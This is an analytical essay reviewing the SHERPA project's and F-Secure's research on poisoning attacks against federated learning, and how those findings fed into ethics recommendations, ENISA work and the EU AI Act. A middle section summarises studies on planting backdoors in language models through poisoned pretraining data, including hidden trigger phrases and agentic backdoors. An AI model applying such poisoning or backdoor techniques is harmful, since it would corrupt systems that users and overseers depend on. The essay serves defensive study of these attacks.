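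With 40,000 models a day, the sensitive setting would discard roughly 2,400 and the cautious one 40. In the earlier test, a setting between these two caught all 4,500 poisoned models and wrongly discarded 3 of 500 harmless ones. At that rate, it would discard about 240 a day. Five hundred models are too few for a precise estimate, but this setting looks like the better compromise. Unfortunately, the researchers did not test it in the larger experiments.

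The sensitive setting may also do less harm than its false positive rate suggests. When Marchal and colleagues measured the average shift of 0.14, EE-detection had discarded 241 of 3,149 harmless models, or 7.7 per cent, which suggests they were using the sensitive setting. PLD barely changed without the discarded models.

One of the figures for AUROR is probably wrong. Marchal and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.3 per cent on 18,736 models from the week of 14 to 20 September, or about 56 models. But they also report that AUROR discarded 568 of the 3,149 models from 16 September alone, or 18 per cent. Their other results support the higher figure. When AUROR caught all 1,000 poisoned models for one pair, 72 per cent of the models it discarded were poisoned, so it must also have discarded about 390 of the 2,149 harmless ones, again 18 per cent. AUROR's grouping of models depends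 on which ones are processed together, so the rate could differ between batches, but the researchers do not explain such a large gap. If the lower figure is an error, it makes AUROR look better than it is, rather than F-Secure's own method.

A more serious problem is that nobody tested EE-detection against an attacker who knew about it. In the tests of robust aggregation, the attacker calculated the false counts for the method in use, but the attacker facing EE-detection did not try to stay inside its boundary. The closest test spread an attack over 50 clients, which makes each poisoned model look more normal. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to the median and the trimmed mean, although they would still have failed on rare pairs.

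*Stealth by Conformity* (2025) illustrates why such tests matter. Attackers who used feedback from the aggregator to disguise their poison increased their success rate by an average of 47 per cent against nine robust aggregation methods. EE-detection would probably still make an attack harder or more expensive, because an attacker who has to stay inside the boundary can report fewer false launches from each client and so has to buy or hijack more clients.

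### Later research on poisoning

Later work supports F-Secure's finding that robust aggregation works poorly when clients' data differ. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) reports that several methods, including the median, lose much of their accuracy in this situation. *ProDiGy* (2025) tested existing methods with ten clients that held very different images, three of which were malicious clients. Under the worst attacks, the existing methods often did no better than random guessing.

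*ProDiGy* and *FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) both propose new aggregation methods that did much better, so D3.5 does not show that robust aggregation cannot work on varied data. I doubt FedTether would protect PLD, though, because it gives less weight to clients that are far from the median, and for a rare pair the attacker can supply the median.

*Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2025) studies simple models trained on tabular data, an area D3.5 had said researchers were neglecting. Its defence estimates how risky each example is, uses the estimates to divide the data among several models, and combines their outputs by vote. It does not discard suspicious data, because false positives can do harm. Like F-Secure's experiments, the paper's do not include an attacker who adapts to the defence.

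More recent experiments have poisoned language models, which learn from huge amounts of text that anyone can publish online. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain phrase. In this case, the models produced gibberish. A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but about 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models learned from over 20 times more clean text than the smallest.

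PLD's counts grow with the network, so an attacker on a network ten times as large would need roughly ten times as many false launches. PLD with the median is more like a language model in this respect, because the attacker only has to outnumber the few honest clients that report the pair, however many others take part.

Souly and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into a useful assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that it could. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the initial training text and kept all the later training clean. In their most successful version, the smallest model showed the hidden behaviour at least once in 32 attempts on 13 per cent of test prompts, and the largest did so on 93 per cent. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests,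 so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) raises a difficulty for any defence that examines training data piece by piece. The researchers trained a small language model on 5,000 lists of numbers generated by another model instructed to answer in German. The requests for these lists all came from a user called Michael, and the lists contained no German. This data had no effect on its own. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists requested by other users or by no named user, the model answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and still answered everyone else in English. The clean lists apparently helped the model learn to link German to the name. So far the researchers have shown this only in small models.

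PLD does not have this problem, because honest counts can only dilute false ones in a sum. But Marchal and colleagues present EE-detection as an example of a general method for defending models. Developers study the likely attacks, find features that distinguish poisoned contributions, and discard whatever looks abnormal. For a language model, a contribution that has no effect when a developer tests it alone may still poison the model when combined with the rest of the data.

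## How the security findings entered SHERPA's ethics and policy recommendations

SHERPA turned F-Secure's findings into a security recommendation and published it on the project's recommendations website. SHERPA recommends that developers of machine learning systems analyse the security risks of each model individually, and it gives an ethical reason for doing so.

### The argument from security to ethics

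According to SHERPA, most safeguards for ethics and human rights in AI rely on the system working as intended. Attacks such as poisoning can prevent that, so technical security is "a necessary condition" for the safeguards.

Suppose a bank checks every January that its loan model treats equally reliable borrowers alike, whichever district they live in. The model retrains each week on recent repayments. In March, somebody feeds it false records of defaults in one district, and the model starts to reject people who live there. The bank's good result from January no longer describes the model.

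The reasoning is sound for cases like this, but the conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. SHERPA's premise covers only "most" safeguards, and some do not depend on the system working. A right to have a person reconsider a decision, or to claim compensation, is most useful after the system has failed. Security is also a matter of degree. No model is completely secure, so if complete security were necessary, no AI system would have working safeguards. A more defensible conclusion is that a system must be secure enough to withstand the attackers it is likely to face.

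A secure system can still be unjust. Amazon's recruitment model marked down women's CVs although no one had attacked it, and better security would not have corrected the bias. Security measures can also make bias harder to discover. For example, an operator who limits queries to stop competitors from copying a model also limits outside researchers who want to test it for bias.

None of this refutes SHERPA, which claims only that security is necessary. But I prefer the view in some later slides by Marchal for WithSecure, where security is one of six "pillars" of trustworthy AI, alongside reliability, fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy.

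### Four pieces of advice and their audience

The recommendation has four points, which SHERPA copied word for word from the second part of D3.5. In plainer language, they are:

- Analyse the threats carefully, because different models and attacks often need different defences.
- Analyse how training data differ across the clients, and what it is realistic to assume about them.
- Monitor the clients' inputs in real time where an attack could cause substantial harm, because good design is often not enough.
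- Consider a managed monitoring service where automatic monitoring cannot identify poisoned inputs reliably.

Marchal and colleagues wrote their advice for the designers, implementers, integrators and operators of models that keep learning from many clients. SHERPA repeats the advice in the same words but addresses it to developers of machine learning systems in general, and it suited the original audience better. Advice about "the clients" means little to a developer who trains a model once on a single dataset, and SHERPA no longer addresses the operators, who would normally do the monitoring.

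The advice on training data has the strongest evidence, because the median failed in F-Secure's experiments when only a few honest clients had reported a rare pair. The advice on threats also has good support, because rejecting negative counts stopped one of the three attacks but had no effect on the other two.

In its four points, SHERPA asks for an analysis of threats but leaves out what I think is the most useful part of F-Secure's method, building the attacks and studying how they work. Marchal and colleagues tell developers to do this after analysing the threats. F-Secure learned most of what it knew about PLD this way, including that weight normalisation, which it had recommended, could make poisoning easier.

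The advice to use a managed service, in which a security company's analysts typically watch a customer's system and investigate alerts, has the weakest evidence. F-Secure sold security services, so it stood to gain if companies followed this advice. It also ran no experiment to test whether analysts improve on automatic monitoring. The closest thing to a test was the three-month trial, in which the researchers examined 20 frequently flagged clients and found an explanation for 19. That is encouraging, but none of the 20 was a known attacker, so the trial could not show whether an analyst would recognise one.

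Analysts' time is another difficulty. If an analyst needs five minutes for each discarded model, the 40 or so that EE-detection discarded each day would take a little over three hours, and the 2,400 discarded at the sensitive setting would take 200 hours. SHERPA suggests a managed service for detectors that are not precise enough, but these are the detectors most likely to produce more false alarms than analysts can handle.

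Still, SHERPA says only that developers should consider such a service, and D1.3 had already described human work as the most effective defence against poisoning. F-Secure's commercial interest is a good reason to want better evidence for the advice, though not a strong reason to reject it. A company with enough skilled staff could also do the work itself.

Five weeks after SHERPA ended, F-Secure published *A security self-assessment questionnaire for machine learning-based systems* (Patel, 2021), a more practical resource that developers could use to review their own systems' resistance to attack.

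### Monitoring and privacy

Monitoring clients protects the people who rely on a model, but it can also intrude on them. SHERPA points out in its cybersecurity case study that learning what is usual means profiling users and watching what they do online. The profiles can reveal things nobody was looking for, such as an employee's applications for other jobs. SHERPA advises organisations to decide in advance who should learn of such discoveries.

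Three people from the University of Twente and F-Secure wrote SHERPA's ethical assessment of AI in security, according to a reprint of the study. The involvement of a security company's employee matters less than it might, because the study examines a different company, a telecommunications business it calls "Company A", and recommends more ethical oversight of the industry.

The evidence is also thin because, apart from published literature, the study relies on one 136-minute group interview with members of Company A's security research team. People may hold back criticism of their employer in front of colleagues, and the study included no interviews with the users whose data the company analyses.

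The interviewees were nevertheless fairly frank. One said that the company's clients were collecting data faster than they could analyse it, so more and more of the data had no obvious purpose. Another warned that a customer can sometimes identify the people in an anonymous dataset by matching it with other data. The case study accidentally provides an example of a similar problem, because it withholds the company's name but names its research laboratory, which is enough to identify the company. One interviewee wanted privacy and data analytics to become regulated industries, like software for medical devices.

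F-Secure's trial shows how much monitoring can reveal, since the researchers could work out what people were doing on most of the flagged clients they examined. Federated learning keeps the original data on each computer, but a table of which programs started which others still contains a good deal of information about the computer's user.

SHERPA's four points set no conditions to protect privacy. The nearest thing to an answer is in the case study, where SHERPA describes how Company A limits access to data:

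- Only one person looks at the data unless there is a clear need for more.
- Staff need special clearance for some data.
- Staff may process some data on the server but may not copy it.
- An analyst can ask for data on one group of phones instead of the whole network.

An operator of EE-detection could apply the same principle by having software check every local model and showing analysts only the flagged ones. Analysts would then see about one in 1,000 harmless models with the cautious setting and about one in 16 with the sensitive setting. The false positive rate is therefore a rough measure of the loss of privacy as well as the work involved.

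This would not be enough, because the software still has to examine each client's table separately. Some cryptographic methods let an aggregator learn the sum of the tables without seeing any single one. They would protect clients much better, but in their simplest form they would leave EE-detection without the individual tables it needs. The clients could not calculate the 18 numbers themselves, since an attacker would send false ones. An operator has to choose between these protections, or find a way to combine them, before building the system, and SHERPA's recommendation contains no guidance on that choice.

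### Publishing dangerous models and attacks

*D1.3 Cyberthreats and countermeasures* also discusses whether it is ethical for researchers to publish a model that criminals could misuse. Some had already decided against it, including OpenAI, which at first withheld the largest version of GPT-2. D1.3 compares this decision to whether to disclose a software flaw. Publishing the flaw may help attackers exploit it, but keeping it secret risks an attacker finding it before anyone has fixed it.

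The case study includes a dilemma from the researcher Wolter Pieters about revealing a flaw in a voting machine. If someone reveals the flaw before an election, people will not trust the machine. If someone reveals it afterwards, people will doubt the result. If nobody reveals it, an attacker may change the result.

As D1.3's comparison suggests, secrecy offers only temporary protection, because other people can find the same flaw or train a similar model. But software usually has an owner who can repair a flaw, so a researcher can tell the owner privately and publish after the repair. No similar repair can stop the public from believing a convincing fake voice. Attackers also have much less use for a published flaw once people install the repair, whereas they can keep using a published model.

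Withholding a model therefore makes the most sense when somebody will use the delay, for instance to develop ways of detecting fakes. There was a fair case for withholding models in 2019, when Patel told Global Security Mag that people were much better at creating convincing fake content than at detecting it.

Flaws in the models themselves are closer to ordinary software flaws, but still differ from them. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that defenders can often find a flaw in ordinary software without exploiting it, and that this seems less true of machine learning. It therefore recommends that researchers make more effort to publish working attacks and that they inform a model's users as well as its vendor.

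F-Secure did something like this with PLD. It published the attacks, with the scoring formula and the number of false launches they needed, about five weeks before it published the defence. I think this was reasonable, because anyone who knew that the aggregator added up the clients' counts could have guessed the basic attack, and operators of similar models had more to gain from the details.

### ENISA and the AI Act

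Marchal and colleagues wrote in October 2020 that they would offer SHERPA's results to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and its working group on AI. They had already discussed the work with two European associations, one for cybersecurity and one for big data, which they hoped would help promote it. It is unclear whether they went on to contact ENISA.

ENISA probably needed little persuading that ethical AI depends on security. Marchal and colleagues quote the announcement of an online workshop on AI security, which said that ethics in AI relies on "solid cybersecurity". At the workshop, ENISA's director, Juhan Lepassaar, said that there were 84 initiatives on ethical principles for AI but no concrete cybersecurity framework, and that the agency was now working on one. Since ENISA and SHERPA already agreed in 2020, their later agreement is poor evidence that one influenced the other.

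ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) came out fourteen months later. None of its 232 references is by SHERPA or F-Secure, and no title among them mentions federated learning, the setting of F-Secure's experiments. The references do include a 2018 paper on using anomaly detection to find poisoned training data, the general idea behind EE-detection.

Some of the conclusions are still similar. ENISA found that no single set of defences suits every model, that researchers had not tested the existing defences in depth, and that some defences reduce a model's performance. It recommended risk assessments for particular uses. F-Secure would have agreed with all of this, as would most people who had read the research. F-Secure's findings could have reached ENISA through its interviews with members of its working group, but there is no evidence that they did.

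ENISA later looked at research projects more directly. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Research* (Ntalampiras, Misuraca and Rossel, 2023) mentions a 2022 review of 44 projects and other initiatives on AI and cybersecurity, most of them EU-funded. Even if the review included SHERPA, this would show only that ENISA knew about the project.

D1.3 itself gives a reason to doubt that advice to developers is enough. It warned, as Professional Security reported, that companies might abandon ethical principles, safety and robustness to ship a product before a competitor. It described this as already common among makers of internet-connected devices. A company in such a hurry is unlikely to follow a voluntary recommendation to analyse its security risks.

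The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with this problem by making security a legal duty for some systems. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including data poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. Unlike SHERPA's recommendation, Article 15 is binding, but it is narrower because it covers only high-risk systems. It does not require real-time monitoring of clients or a managed service.

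The overlap is not evidence that SHERPA influenced the law. Researchers had studied these attacks for years, and ENISA's reference list includes a 2009 paper on corrupting spam filters.

The Act as passed applied Article 15 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amended text gives the date in force.

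PLD itself would probably fall outside Article 15. The Act treats some safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its preamble excludes components that serve only cybersecurity.
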